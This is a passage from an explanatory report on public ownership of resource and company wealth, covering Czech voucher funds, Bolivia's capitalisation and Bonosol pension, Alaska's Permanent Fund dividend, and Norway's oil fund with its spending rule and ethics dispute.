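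The best-known funds belonged to Viktor Kožený, a young businessman who called his company Harvard Capital and Consulting, though it had no connection with the university. He promised people at least ten times the price of their booklet after a year. Such funds soon controlled much of Czech industry, and some managers moved assets from the companies and funds they ran to businesses they owned, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. Kožený left for the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Prague court convicted him in his absence of defrauding the funds' shareholders.

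About 53% of the participants in the survey had not sold any of their shares. Keeping their shares, as the designers hoped, did not protect them from the fund managers who controlled those shares. The right to sell therefore cannot fully explain what went wrong in these programmes.

### Bolivia's half-share in its companies

Bolivia's president from 1993 to 1997, Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada, brought private investors into the state companies for oil and gas, electricity, telecommunications, railways and air travel. An investor bought about half of each company by putting new money into the company, not into the treasury. The government called this capitalisation.

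For example, suppose a state company is worth $100 million. It issues as many new shares as it already has, and an investor pays $100 million for them. The company now owns its old assets plus $100 million in cash, so it is worth $200 million. The existing shares are now half of the company but are still worth $100 million. They keep their value only if the investor pays a fair price and the company invests the money well. The Sanders bill on AI companies also involves half of each company's stock, but would move the shares from private owners to the public.

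Employees bought a small part of the remaining shares, and most of the rest went into a Collective Capitalisation Fund. The fund was worth about $1.7 billion, a quarter of Bolivia's yearly output, according to *Pensions, Poverty and Household Investments in Bolivia* (Martinez, 2004). Two private pension companies held the shares and were to pay the citizens, according to a 1997 workshop at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

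Every Bolivian who was at least 21 in 1995, about 3.5 million people, gained the right to a yearly payment for life from the age of 65. The payment was called the Bonosol, short for *bono solidario* (solidarity bond). The fund also paid funeral costs (Gamboa Rivera 2006, *Evaluación de la sostenibilidad del pago del Bonosol*). If the fund had been divided equally, each person would have received about $490, but no one could withdraw or sell a share.

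Younger Bolivians gained nothing from the fund's shares. The United Nations' *Bonosol "Bono Solidario" (1997-2007)* attributes the age limit to estimates of how much the fund could afford. Those who qualified still had to live to 65 to collect. Life expectancy at birth was 62.5 years in 2000, but infant deaths lower that figure, so an adult's chances of reaching 65 were better than it suggests. Poor people were probably the least likely to collect.

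### A payment that changed with the government

The first Bonosol, in May 1997, was $248, equal to half a year's income for a poor Bolivian and about ten months' income for an extremely poor one. Sánchez de Lozada said that for many it would be the largest sum they ever saw, enough to buy two oxen or a milk cow.

The payment also came just before a presidential election. Valdez Montoya wrote beforehand that the government was determined to pay at least part of it by polling day, and critics called it an attempt to buy votes. The president could not stand again, but his party was running.

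The fund needed about $90 million for the payment, but its dividends from 1995 and 1996 covered only half. The pension companies borrowed the other $45 million or so from banks, with shares in three electricity companies as security. To pay $248 every year, the fund would have had to sell some of its shares.

Hugo Banzer, a former military dictator, won the election. His government barred the pension companies from borrowing more or selling shares to pay the Bonosol, and nobody received one in 1998. It argued that giving the money to the elderly was arbitrary, and it preferred other social projects. It also proposed turning 70% of the fund into "popular shares" for people who had been between 21 and 50 in 1995, who could have used them as security for a loan, but the plan never took effect.

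Payments resumed at the end of 2000 under a new name, the Bolivida, at $60 a year. People received $120 in 2001 for the years 1998 and 1999, and another $120 in 2002 for 2000 and 2001. The original law had guaranteed $248 a year for the first five years, a total of $1,240, but someone who was already 65 in 1997 received $488 for those years.

The cut had a financial reason as well as a political one. The Banzer government's payment of $60 each to about 360,000 people cost the fund roughly $22 million a year, which it could pay from dividends without selling shares. Sánchez de Lozada's larger payment required regular sales.

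Sánchez de Lozada returned to the presidency in 2002 after promising to restore the Bonosol, and in 2003 he set it at 1,800 bolivianos, about $250. His government raised the money by selling one twelfth of the collective fund to Bolivian workers' individual retirement accounts for $128 million. Many people objected because workers had no say in the purchase and it made their pensions depend on the performance of the former state companies. Protesters forced the president from office later that year, but the payments continued.

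### From company shares to gas taxes

Evo Morales became president in 2006 and nationalised the gas industry that May. His decree transferred the collective fund's shares in three oil and gas companies to the state oil company, which paid the fund nothing for them. The decree also committed the state to replacing the dividends that had helped to pay for the Bonosol. The government later took back telephone and electricity companies. Officials had expected the restored Bonosol to run until 2085, but the state took over the fund's most valuable shares within three years.

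A law of November 2007 replaced the Bonosol with the Renta Dignidad, or dignity pension. It lowered the qualifying age from 65 to 60 and dropped the rule that limited the benefit to people born by 1974. People without another pension received 2,400 bolivianos a year, a third more than the Bonosol, and people with one received 1,800. The money came mainly from a tax on oil and gas. Much of that revenue had previously gone to regional and local governments, and regional governors protested. The payment was now a tax-funded pension, with no link to anyone's stake in a company.

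The Renta Dignidad reaches 91% of Bolivians over 60 and costs about 1% of the country's output, according to Mendizabal and Escobar in *Redistribution of wealth and old age social protection in Bolivia*. Only 14% have a pension from their own contributions. After Morales fell in 2019, the interim government formed by his opponents kept paying the Renta Dignidad. The payment is vulnerable because it relies on gas revenue, which has fallen sharply since the mid-2010s as production declined.

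### What the payments did for households

Martinez studied the smaller payment of 2001 and 2002. He compared households whose oldest member had just passed the qualifying age with households whose oldest member was slightly too young. These households should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden gap between them probably comes from the payment. To check that the gap had not existed already, he looked at the same ages in 1999 and 2000, when nobody was paid. The surveys covered 19,986 households, and his analysis of food consumption used 12,246 whose oldest member was between 35 and 90.

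Households with an eligible member consumed 6.3% more food, an increase worth 97% of the payment. Almost all of the increase was in rural households, where food consumption rose by about 165% of the payment. City households had no clear change in food consumption but spent more on other goods.

A family can gain more than it receives only if it invests some of the money. Rural families spent more on farm supplies, owned more animals, and ate more meat and vegetables that they had produced themselves. Martinez estimates that each boliviano invested produced about 1.6 bolivianos' worth of food within a year. That is a very high return, and the estimate is based on only two years of payments and the assumption that families ate everything they produced. The evidence that consumption rose is stronger than the evidence for how much it rose.

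*Intended and Unintended Effects of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2015) compared people who became eligible when the qualifying age fell in 2007 with people whose eligibility did not change, before and after the reform. Women who qualified worked less and earned less, which offset part of the payment in their households. Men's households received more income from outside work, but the rise in total income per person was too small to distinguish from chance. Working less at 60 may benefit someone who has farmed since childhood, even though it lowers their measured income.

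Mendizabal and Escobar, who both worked for the Bolivian government's policy analysis unit, are more positive. They link the pension to significant rises in income and consumption and a substantial fall in poverty. Together, the evaluations suggest that the payments helped poor households, especially rural ones, but their estimates of how much household income rose differ.

No comparable figures exist for Russia because a voucher was worth so little. Even at $20, slightly below its price in late 1993, a voucher was worth a twelfth of one Bonosol payment, and people received it only once.

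### What the right to sell changed

Ownership became concentrated faster because Russians could sell their shares and vouchers. Managers and investors bought them from people who needed cash or distrusted the scheme, at prices that later looked far too low. The personal accounts in the 1991 law would have stopped people from selling vouchers for the price of a meal, but would not have stopped managers from joining with workers to buy 51% of a company, issuing new shares to themselves or selling its assets to their own firms. A ban on selling protects citizens only if their shares also pay something, which requires enforceable rules on dividends, dilution and self-dealing.

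Bolivians could not sell their stakes, so no outsider could buy them out cheaply. But the fund had no individual owners who could refuse a change, and each new government rewrote the terms. Banzer's government stopped the payment and later resumed it at a lower level, Sánchez de Lozada's restored it by selling shares, and Morales's took the shares. In 1997, some pension specialists warned that governments would be tempted to use the fund for public projects and suggested making individual Bolivians its owners. That would have made the money harder to take, but if the owners had been free to sell, ownership could have become concentrated, as it did in Russia.

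The payment proved harder to abolish than the fund. Banzer's government brought it back in reduced form after three years, and Morales's government replaced the lost dividends and then raised the payment for people without another pension. Elderly Bolivians had come to expect the money and had no reason to care whether it came from shares or from a gas tax. But the Bonosol reached only about one Bolivian in twenty, unlike Alaska's dividend, which goes to residents of all ages, so suspending the Bonosol in 1998 left most voters no worse off that year.

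## Alaska's Permanent Fund and its yearly dividend

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to almost all its residents, including children, since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, a pooled public fund that holds part of the state's oil and mineral income. Campaigners for a public share in AI profits often cite the fund as a model. Politicians have set the size of the payment each year since 2016, and it is now much smaller than the formula in state law would give.

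### How oil money becomes a protected fund

In 1967 oil companies discovered a huge field at Prudhoe Bay, on state-owned land. Alaska's entire budget was $124 million in 1969, but the state took in $3.7 billion from petroleum in the 1981 fiscal year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). The state had also raised $900 million from a sale of drilling leases in 1969. It spent that money within a few years, and many Alaskans felt they had little to show for it.

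In 1976 Alaskans voted about two to one for a constitutional amendment creating the Permanent Fund. The state must put at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease rentals and similar receipts into the fund. A royalty is the landowner's share of what a company extracts. Alaska also taxes oil production and oil companies' profits, but it does not have to deposit any of that tax money, so the fund receives well under a quarter of the state's total oil revenue.

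Alaska's constitution largely bans reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted elected politicians to decide on spending every year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but it was vaguer about how the fund's income could be used. It required that income to go into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and Alaskans later went to court over that phrase.

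The fund has two accounts. The principal holds the deposits of mineral revenue, and nobody can spend it without another constitutional amendment. The earnings reserve holds the investment income, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority if the governor agrees, as the Petersburg Pilot explained in *Permanent Fund could run out of spendable money in three years* (2023). This income includes share dividends, interest, rent and profits from sales. A gain in a share's value does not count as income until the fund sells the share, according to *Transparency in Reporting* by the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state-owned body that manages the investments.

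The fund was worth $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). About 65% of this, $59.4 billion, was principal, which the constitution fully protects. Another $14.4 billion was unrealised gains on the principal's investments. The remaining $18.1 billion was in the earnings reserve, which the state can spend, and $4.0 billion of it was already committed to the next year's budget. The unrealised gains will move into the earnings reserve as the corporation sells the investments.

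Inflation also reduces the purchasing power of the principal. The legislature has moved $27.6 billion of earnings into the principal to offset inflation, plus $8.3 billion to enlarge it, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *49 Forward* (2025). The constitution requires neither kind of transfer. In the year to June 2026 the legislature made no transfer for inflation, although the corporation put the amount needed at $1.5 billion. The principal rose only from $58.9 billion to $59.4 billion that year, roughly the $535 million it received in royalties.

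### Why everyone receives the same amount

Under the first dividend law, passed in 1980, each adult was to receive $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. A resident since statehood would receive $1,050, and someone with one year of residence would receive $50. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

The state argued that the law encouraged people to stay, encouraged careful management of the fund, and rewarded residents for past contributions. In June 1982 the US Supreme Court struck the law down under the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts a state's power to treat people differently without good reason. The justices held that paying extra for the years before 1980 could not influence anyone's later behaviour, and that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose. They reasoned that if a state could do that,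 it could also set university tuition by length of residence.

Alaska switched to equal payments, extended eligibility to children, and sent out the first cheques later that year. Each person received $1,000, which is more than $3,000 in 2026 prices. Legislators chose the amount as an arbitrary round number, according to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026).

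Residents must apply every year between January and the end of March, online or on paper. Parents apply for their children. An applicant must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay, and some criminal convictions disqualify people. The state pays most applicants in October. More than 600,000 of about 740,000 residents received the 2026 dividend, which is over four in five even without automatic enrolment. Most of the rest are probably newcomers, people who spent too long outside the state, prisoners, and people who missed the deadline.

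### One year's dividend, worked from the formula

From 1983 to 2015 the state calculated the dividend using a formula in its statutes. The Alaska Supreme Court set out the formula and the 2016 figures in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), including the $1.362 billion total due for dividends that year. Readers can work out the earlier steps of the calculation from that total.

| Step | Rule | 2016 |
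|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add up the fund's income over five fiscal years | about $12.97 billion |
| 2 | Take 21% of that total | about $2.72 billion |
| 3 | Move half of the result to a dividend account | $1.362 billion |
| 4 | Subtract some state costs and divide by the number of eligible people | about $2,050 each |

The formula takes 21% of five years' income, which is about one average year's income, and pays out a little more than half of an average year's income. Because it covers five years, a single good or bad year has limited influence on the cheque.

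Alaskans received $1,022 in 2016. The legislature had approved the full $1.362 billion, but Governor Bill Walker cut it to $695.65 million, about half.

The gap between the full dividend and the amount paid has since widened. In December 2025 the governor's office estimated the full 2026 dividend at $3,650. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) announced $1,200, including a one-off $200 for energy costs. That estimate came before a very good year for the fund, which realised $8.2 billion of income by June 2026. Under the formula, that year's income would add about $1,380 a year to each person's dividend for five years, which is more than the 2026 payment.

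### The veto and the court ruling

Politicians had wanted to use the fund's earnings for public services long before 2016. In 1999, after oil prices collapsed, the state asked voters whether it should use part of the earnings to help balance the budget, once it had paid dividends and protected the fund against inflation. About 83% voted no. The vote was only advisory, but for the next sixteen years the state paid the dividend the formula required.

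Oil prices fell again from 2014, and the state faced deficits of billions of dollars. Governor Walker used his veto to halve the dividend. He called this the most difficult decision of his time in office but said it was necessary to protect future dividends (Associated Press, 2017). Overriding the veto would have taken three quarters of the legislature, which met that July but did not vote on an override.

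Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued the state. They argued that the phrase "unless otherwise provided by law" in the 1976 amendment let the legislature pay dividends automatically each year, without the risk of a veto. The judges ruled that the amendment exempted money going into the fund, but not the fund's income, from the ban on dedicated revenue. The legislature therefore has to approve each dividend like any other spending, and a governor can veto it. Legislators had approved the money every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this legal question, so residents had grown used to a payment that looked automatic.

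The formula is still in the statutes. But the ruling allowed legislators to ignore it, and since then they have usually paid whatever the state could afford without drawing on its savings, the Juneau Empire reported.

### The 2018 rule and the fights since

In 2018 the legislature adopted a rule that lets the state draw a percentage of the fund's average value over five earlier years, at first 5.25% and now 5%. Previously, the amount available depended on when managers sold investments. The fund's value averaged $79.9 billion from 2021 to 2025, so the state may draw $4.0 billion for the 2027 fiscal year.

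The rule limits the total draw but does not divide it between dividends and public services, and politicians have argued over the split ever since. Before 2018, almost all the money withdrawn from the earnings reserve for current spending went to residents. The first draw under the rule, in the 2019 fiscal year, was $2.7 billion, of which $1 billion paid for dividends of $1,600 and the rest for services, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Permanent Fund grew by $1.4B in last fiscal year* (2019). Dividends received 37% of that draw. In 2026 the basic $1,000 dividend cost a little over $600 million, or about 16% of the $4.0 billion draw.

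Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends. To help pay for them, he proposed deep cuts to the state university and other services in 2019, which prompted a campaign to remove him from office. He proposed a formula dividend in all eight of his budgets, but the legislature never agreed to one, according to the Juneau Independent.

The dividend has varied with oil revenue and yearly negotiations. It was $1,114 in 2021 (Juneau Empire, *Revenue Department announces 2021 PFD amount*, 2021). It rose to $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, when high oil prices increased state revenue. In 2024 it was $1,702, again including an energy payment (Petersburg Pilot, *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3*, 2024).

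Lawmakers usually approve a total, which the revenue department divides by the number of recipients. In 2025 they instead set the amount per person, at $1,000 (Brooks, 2025). That was the lowest dividend ever after adjusting for inflation. The basic payment stayed at $1,000 in 2026, but higher oil prices during the Iran war added $200, according to *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026).

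The full dividend that Dunleavy sought for 2026 would have cost about $2.3 billion, leaving $1.7 billion of that year's draw for services instead of about $3.4 billion. His plan had a $1.5 billion deficit and would have used more than half of the state's separate budget reserve, which legislators can tap only with a three-quarters vote, according to another Juneau Independent report. Paying the full amount every year would therefore require new taxes, large cuts to services, or larger withdrawals from the fund. Alaska has no state income tax or statewide sales tax.

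Walker, who ran for governor again in 2026, proposed ending the programme with a final payment of $10,000 per person (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). Paying about 624,000 recipients would cost $6.2 billion, well over half of the realised earnings that the legislature had not yet committed. A resident who invested the $10,000 and earned 5% would receive $500 a year, half the current basic dividend. The offer would be good value only for people who expected the dividend to keep shrinking, planned to leave, or needed cash immediately, and anyone born later would get nothing.

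Walker lost, and the governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the constitution's provisions on the fund, according to *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026). The fund's trustees also want an amendment. Theirs would merge the two accounts, protect the whole fund and limit withdrawals to what it earns after inflation, but leave the legislature to divide the money between services and dividends. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for a larger dividend, objects that only merging the accounts would secure the government's income and leave families' income unprotected. A working group of legislators that Kreiss-Tomkins helped to lead in 2021 had recommended settling both questions at once, along with a limit on state spending.

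Politics also affects the corporation that invests the money. The governor appoints its six trustees, two of whom are heads of state departments. In December 2021 the trustees dismissed the chief executive, Angela Rodell, who had opposed drawing more than the rule allowed while Dunleavy was seeking larger dividends. Rodell called the dismissal political retaliation. Investigators hired by the legislature found no evidence that the governor had ordered it, but the case shows how a dispute over payments can affect the management of a fund.

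### Whether people work less

A guaranteed payment could reduce employment if people use it to work less, but it could also create jobs as people spend it in local shops. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu measured the combined effect in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022).

Because no state without a dividend closely resembles Alaska, Jones and Marinescu compared it with a weighted average of other states, a method called synthetic control. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched Alaska's employment and population in the years before the dividend began in 1982. This average, made up mostly of Utah and Wyoming, served as an estimate of what Alaska would have looked like without a dividend. They used data from the US government's monthly employment survey from 1977 to 2014. They also ran the same test on states that had no dividend, to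 see how large a gap between a state and its weighted average can arise by chance.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect of the dividend on the share of people with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, than in those that sell mostly outside the state. This fits the idea that recipients' spending created work and offset any drop in people's willingness to work.

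The comparison is limited because only five years of data precede the first dividend, which came in the middle of an oil boom, and because Alaska abolished its income tax at almost the same time. Other economists have found that individuals cut their hours slightly when dividends are larger. Total employment could still stay the same, since one person's shorter week may open a job for somebody else. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000, far less than a person can live on, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to replace a wage.

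### How households spend the money

Alaskans know roughly when the dividend will arrive, and the amount is public before payday. According to standard economic theory, people who expect a payment and have savings should spread the spending over the whole year. Lorenz Kueng tested this in *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (2018) with transaction records from users of a personal finance service that tracked their bank accounts and credit cards.

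On average, households spent about 25% of the dividend on everyday goods and services within three months of receiving it. Richer households spent a larger share than poorer ones. Those with high incomes and plenty of cash in the bank spent more than half, although they could easily have bought the same things before the dividend arrived. Kueng argues that they lose very little by being careless with a sum that is tiny compared with their income. Low-income households planned better, probably because a mistake hurts them more.

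An earlier study by Chang-Tai Hsieh (2003) found no jump in Alaskan households' spending when the dividend arrived. Hsieh had to rely on a national spending survey that covered few Alaskans, and Kueng's records from a finance app were more precise. But the app's users are not typical, and the poorest Alaskans are the least likely to appear in such records. Some recipients have an immediate use for the money, such as a mother and two sons described in Fortune (2025) who planned to use their combined $3,000 to pay a $2,600 bill.

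A single yearly payment also has side effects. *Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Guettabi and Reimer, 2020) compares daily police reports in Anchorage before and after payday. Incidents involving alcohol and drugs rose 14% the day after the payment and were 10% higher over the following four weeks, while property crime fell 8%. A state could probably reduce such spikes by paying monthly.

### Poverty and Alaska Natives

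The clearest benefit is to poor families. Official poverty figures miss part of it because the Census Bureau does not ask about the income of children under 15, which leaves out their dividends. In *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), Matthew Berman and Random Reamey added the missing payments and compared each household's income with and without dividends. They estimated that the dividend lifted 15,000 to 25,000 people above the poverty line each year, or roughly 2% to 3% of the population.

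In *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples* (2018), Berman found that the dividend cut the poverty rate among rural Alaska Natives from about 28% to 22%. Many of them live in remote villages with few paid jobs and have large families, which receive more because the dividend is paid per person. The cash also buys fuel and ammunition for the hunting and fishing that provide much of their food. Berman found that the effect had weakened since 2000 as the dividend lost value.

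These estimates assume that people would have earned the same amount without the dividend. Jones and Marinescu's result makes that assumption reasonable for the state as a whole, though it may not hold in every village. The poverty line ignores Alaska's high prices, so some families above it are still poor in practice.

In 2016 Gunnar Knapp, Berman and Mouhcine Guettabi, economists at the University of Alaska, compared ways to close the state's deficit and found that cutting the dividend by $1,000 would push another 12,000 to 15,000 people below the poverty line. An income or sales tax that raised the same amount would have taken less from the poorest households.

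A dividend cut takes a larger share of income from poorer families because everybody loses the same amount. In 2026 the state paid $1,200 per person, which was $2,450 less than the full formula dividend. A family of four therefore lost $9,800, or about 20% of an income of $50,000 but 2% of $500,000. The federal government taxes the dividend as income, so the richer family would also lose less after tax. Keithley makes a similar argument in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026). The argument holds when a dividend cut is compared with an income tax, but if the state paid for larger dividends by closing rural schools or cutting health care, poorer families could end up worse off.

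### A disagreement about inequality

An equal payment narrows the gap between high and low incomes when it arrives, but researchers disagree about its longer-run effect on that gap.

Scott Goldsmith, a University of Alaska economist, reported in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend: An Experiment in Wealth Distribution* (2002) that incomes had risen 28% in about ten years for the poorest fifth of Alaskan families and 7% for the richest fifth. In the United States as a whole, they had risen 12% for the poorest fifth and 26% for the richest. Goldsmith thought the dividend had contributed to Alaska's different pattern, but the state was also losing highly paid oil jobs in those years, which would have held down incomes at the top.

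Kate Kozminski and Jungho Baek reached the opposite conclusion in *Can an Oil-Rich Economy Reduce Its Income Inequality?* (2017). They compared yearly figures for inequality and the dividend and found that, after controlling for other influences, larger dividends were associated with higher inequality in both the short and the long run. This might be because richer households invest their dividends and collect more income later, while poorer households spend theirs at once.

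Neither study is conclusive. Goldsmith compared trends without isolating the dividend's effect. Kozminski and Baek had only a few decades of yearly data, from a state where oil prices drive wages, public spending and business profits as well as the fund. The size of the effect they found is also hard to explain, since a well-off family that invests a $1,500 dividend at 5% earns an extra $75 a year. The evidence that the dividend reduces poverty is much stronger than the evidence that it raises or lowers inequality.

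The fund is worth about $124,000 per resident, far more than many families own, although none of it counts as household wealth. The 2026 payment was about 1% of that amount.

### Whether the dividend protects the fund

Jay Hammond, governor from 1974 to 1982, pushed for both the fund and the dividend. He believed that Alaskans would guard the fund if they received money from it every year, because politicians who wanted to raid it would then face opposition from several hundred thousand recipients. The 1980 dividend law accordingly listed greater public involvement in the fund's management among its aims. Supporters of dividends elsewhere often make the same argument, that payments create a constituency of voters with a reason to defend the scheme.

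No government has spent any of the fund's principal in fifty years, which seems to support Hammond's view that the dividend would protect it. But spending the principal would have required winning a statewide vote to change the constitution, so the constitutional ban might have been enough without a dividend. Norway's oil fund has also grown steadily, although it pays individuals nothing.

The earnings reserve is a better test, because the constitution lets a simple majority of legislators spend it. For decades they could have used it for roads, schools or tax cuts, but they paid dividends and chose to move almost $36 billion into the protected principal. The 1999 vote suggests they had good reason to fear the voters. The state has paid a dividend every year since 1982, through several collapses in the oil price, while Bolivia's government stopped the Bonosol after a single payment.

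Public support for the dividend did not protect its size. Walker halved the cheque in 2016 and the legislature let the veto stand. Dunleavy's victory two years later showed that the issue could win an election, but dividend supporters still could not get the full amount through the legislature. Their opponents had their own supporters, including teachers, ferry passengers, hospital patients and everyone who preferred a smaller dividend to a state income tax. By the fund's fiftieth year, money drawn from it supplied more than half of the state's unrestricted revenue. Legislators who depend on that money have an equally strong interest in keeping the fund healthy and the dividend small.

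People who want a larger cheque may also do a poor job of protecting the fund. Alaska's lawyers argued in the Zobel case that if the state divided the income equally among a growing population, residents would expect their own shares to shrink and would press for the largest possible payments at once, even if that meant riskier investments. Since 2016 people have pressed for larger withdrawals rather than riskier investments, but the conflict is similar. Paying the full dividend on top of existing services would have required the state to drain its budget reserve and then take more from the fund than the 5% rule allows.

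## Norway's oil fund, which pays no one directly

Norway has put its oil income into a pooled public fund since 1996 and has never paid individuals directly from it. The Government Pension Fund Global, or Oil Fund, is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner (about $2.3 trillion) on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Nobody has a pension account in it. Norwegians benefit through the state budget, where the fund's money pays for more than a quarter of spending.

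### From the oil fields to the budget

The Norwegian state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns stakes in many of the fields and two thirds of Equinor, the biggest producer. For 2026 the government expected 557 billion kroner from petroleum and planned to spend 36 billion of it on its own oil activities, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. The other 521 billion goes into the fund. Norway saves a much larger share of its oil income than Alaska, which has to deposit only a quarter of its royalties and none of its oil taxes.

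Money can leave the fund only through the state budget. Each year parliament votes to transfer enough to cover the gap between the state's ordinary income, which is mostly taxes, and its spending on everything except oil. The 2026 budget planned a transfer of 452 billion kroner, 69 billion less than the oil income going in, so the fund could also keep all its investment returns.

### A limit of 4%, then 3%

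Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that ties spending from the fund, over time, to its expected return after inflation. If the estimate of that return is right, the fund keeps its purchasing power permanently. The government first estimated the return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget. The guideline is a political agreement, and an ordinary majority in parliament could vote to exceed it.

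In a normal year the state aims to spend less than 3% of the fund's value, because it takes out more in recessions. The finance ministry estimates that drawing 2.7% in normal times works out at about 3% in the long run. When the fund loses value, the state spreads any spending cuts over several years so that a stock market crash does not immediately reduce public services such as hospital care.

The ministry applies the limit to a smoothed measure of spending, which leaves out temporary swings in tax revenue. In 2026, for example, a change in the timing of income tax payments brought in a large one-off sum, so the smoothed figure in that year's budget proposal was 579 billion kroner, compared with a planned transfer of 452 billion.

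The rule limits the percentage drawn from the fund much better than the amount. The smoothed spending figure rose 41%, from 410 billion kroner in 2024 to 579 billion in the 2026 proposal, while the percentage drawn rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%. A rising stock market let the government spend more without breaking the guideline.

### One year's withdrawal per resident

Parliament adopted spending of 584 billion kroner for 2026. In May the government proposed cutting this to 579 billion, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026). Five parties later agreed to keep the original amount, according to *Enighet om revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026*, a statement from the governing Labour Party (Arbeiderpartiet).

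| Step | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fund value at the start of the year | 21,268 billion kroner |
| Limit at 3% | 638 billion kroner |
| Spending adopted | 584 billion kroner |
| Percentage drawn | 2.7% |
| Divided by about 5.6 million residents | about 104,000 kroner each |

At the October 2026 exchange rate, 104,000 kroner is about $10,900, roughly nine times Alaska's 2026 dividend. The whole fund is worth about $397,000 per resident. Under the old 4% estimate, parliament could have spent another 267 billion kroner, or about 48,000 kroner per resident, without exceeding the guideline.

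To send people this money without cutting other spending, the state would have to replace 584 billion kroner in its budget. Taxes on the economy outside oil were due to raise about 1,560 billion kroner in 2026, so they would have to rise by more than a third to cover the gap.

For 2027 the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, again 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). The government has no majority in parliament, and the budget deal in November added 7.4 billion kroner, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reported. The addition equals about 0.03% of the fund. So far, Norwegian parties have bargained over only small amounts of oil money.

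### Who decides what the fund owns

The finance ministry sets the investment strategy, and parliament approves the most important choices, such as keeping 70% of the fund in shares. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money through its division Norges Bank Investment Management. The division chooses investments without instructions from ministers, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026).

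The managers have limited freedom too. The ministry gives them a benchmark, an index of thousands of companies and bonds, and restricts how far they can depart from it. About 97% of the fund's value comes from the money the state put in and the return on that benchmark. Management cost 0.038% of the fund in 2025, about a thirtieth of the fee on South Korea's growth fund.

The fund invests only outside Norway, mainly because spending the oil money at home would push up prices and the value of the krone. This also means that no minister can press the fund to rescue a failing Norwegian shipyard.

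The fund can hold at most 10% of the voting shares in a listed company, so it does not control the companies it invests in. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, according to Fortune (2026).

Anyone can search the fund's investments for every year since 1998 on the website of its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, which now updates the list twice a year, according to its *Positive return on the fund's investments*. The central bank's governor also answers to parliament's finance committee, as Ida Wolden Bache did in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026).

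### The dispute over ethical exclusions

The fund long had a set procedure for excluding companies. Its guidelines ruled out companies that made certain products, such as tobacco and nuclear weapons, or contributed to serious harm, such as human rights abuses. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended exclusions, and the central bank's board made the decisions and published the reasons.

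In August 2025 the newspaper Aftenposten reported that the fund owned part of an Israeli company that serviced fighter jets used in Gaza. The fund soon sold its shares in several Israeli companies. Later that month the central bank excluded five Israeli banks and Caterpillar, the American bulldozer maker, from the fund. The exclusions angered Republican politicians in the United States, where the fund has more than half of its investments. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg warned that the guidelines behind the exclusions could also force the fund to sell its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet because of their business with the Israeli state.

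Stoltenberg told parliament on October 23 that the ethical framework needed a review, and parliament voted for one on November 4. Three days later the ministry appointed a committee and introduced temporary guidelines. Under these, the council can still alert the central bank to a company. The bank can then raise the matter as a shareholder but can't exclude the company on ethical grounds. ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, objects in its timeline *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that parliament skipped its usual committee stage.

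Other parties wanted the opposite. On November 29, Labour's partners agreed to support the budget in return for a clause asking the government to press the central bank over the fund's investments and the Genocide Convention, The Jerusalem Post reported.

The committee delivered its report in October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) sets out the committee's main proposals. The council would go on assessing companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The central bank would normally try to influence a company first and could exclude it if that failed. The fund would also be allowed to buy shares in nuclear weapons producers based in allied countries that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

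The Greens, the Liberals and the Socialist Left immediately criticised the nuclear proposal, which the Greens called "completely crazy", while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Labour needs votes from the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budgets, so those two parties may be able to block or soften the change. The government will hold a public consultation before it makes a proposal.

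The central bank kept its independence in one important sense, because no minister told it to buy or sell a particular company. But politicians suspended the exclusion rules within about two weeks, when applying them threatened some of the fund's largest holdings and its relations with Washington. That is a weakness if the rules are meant to bind the state even when following them is against its interests.

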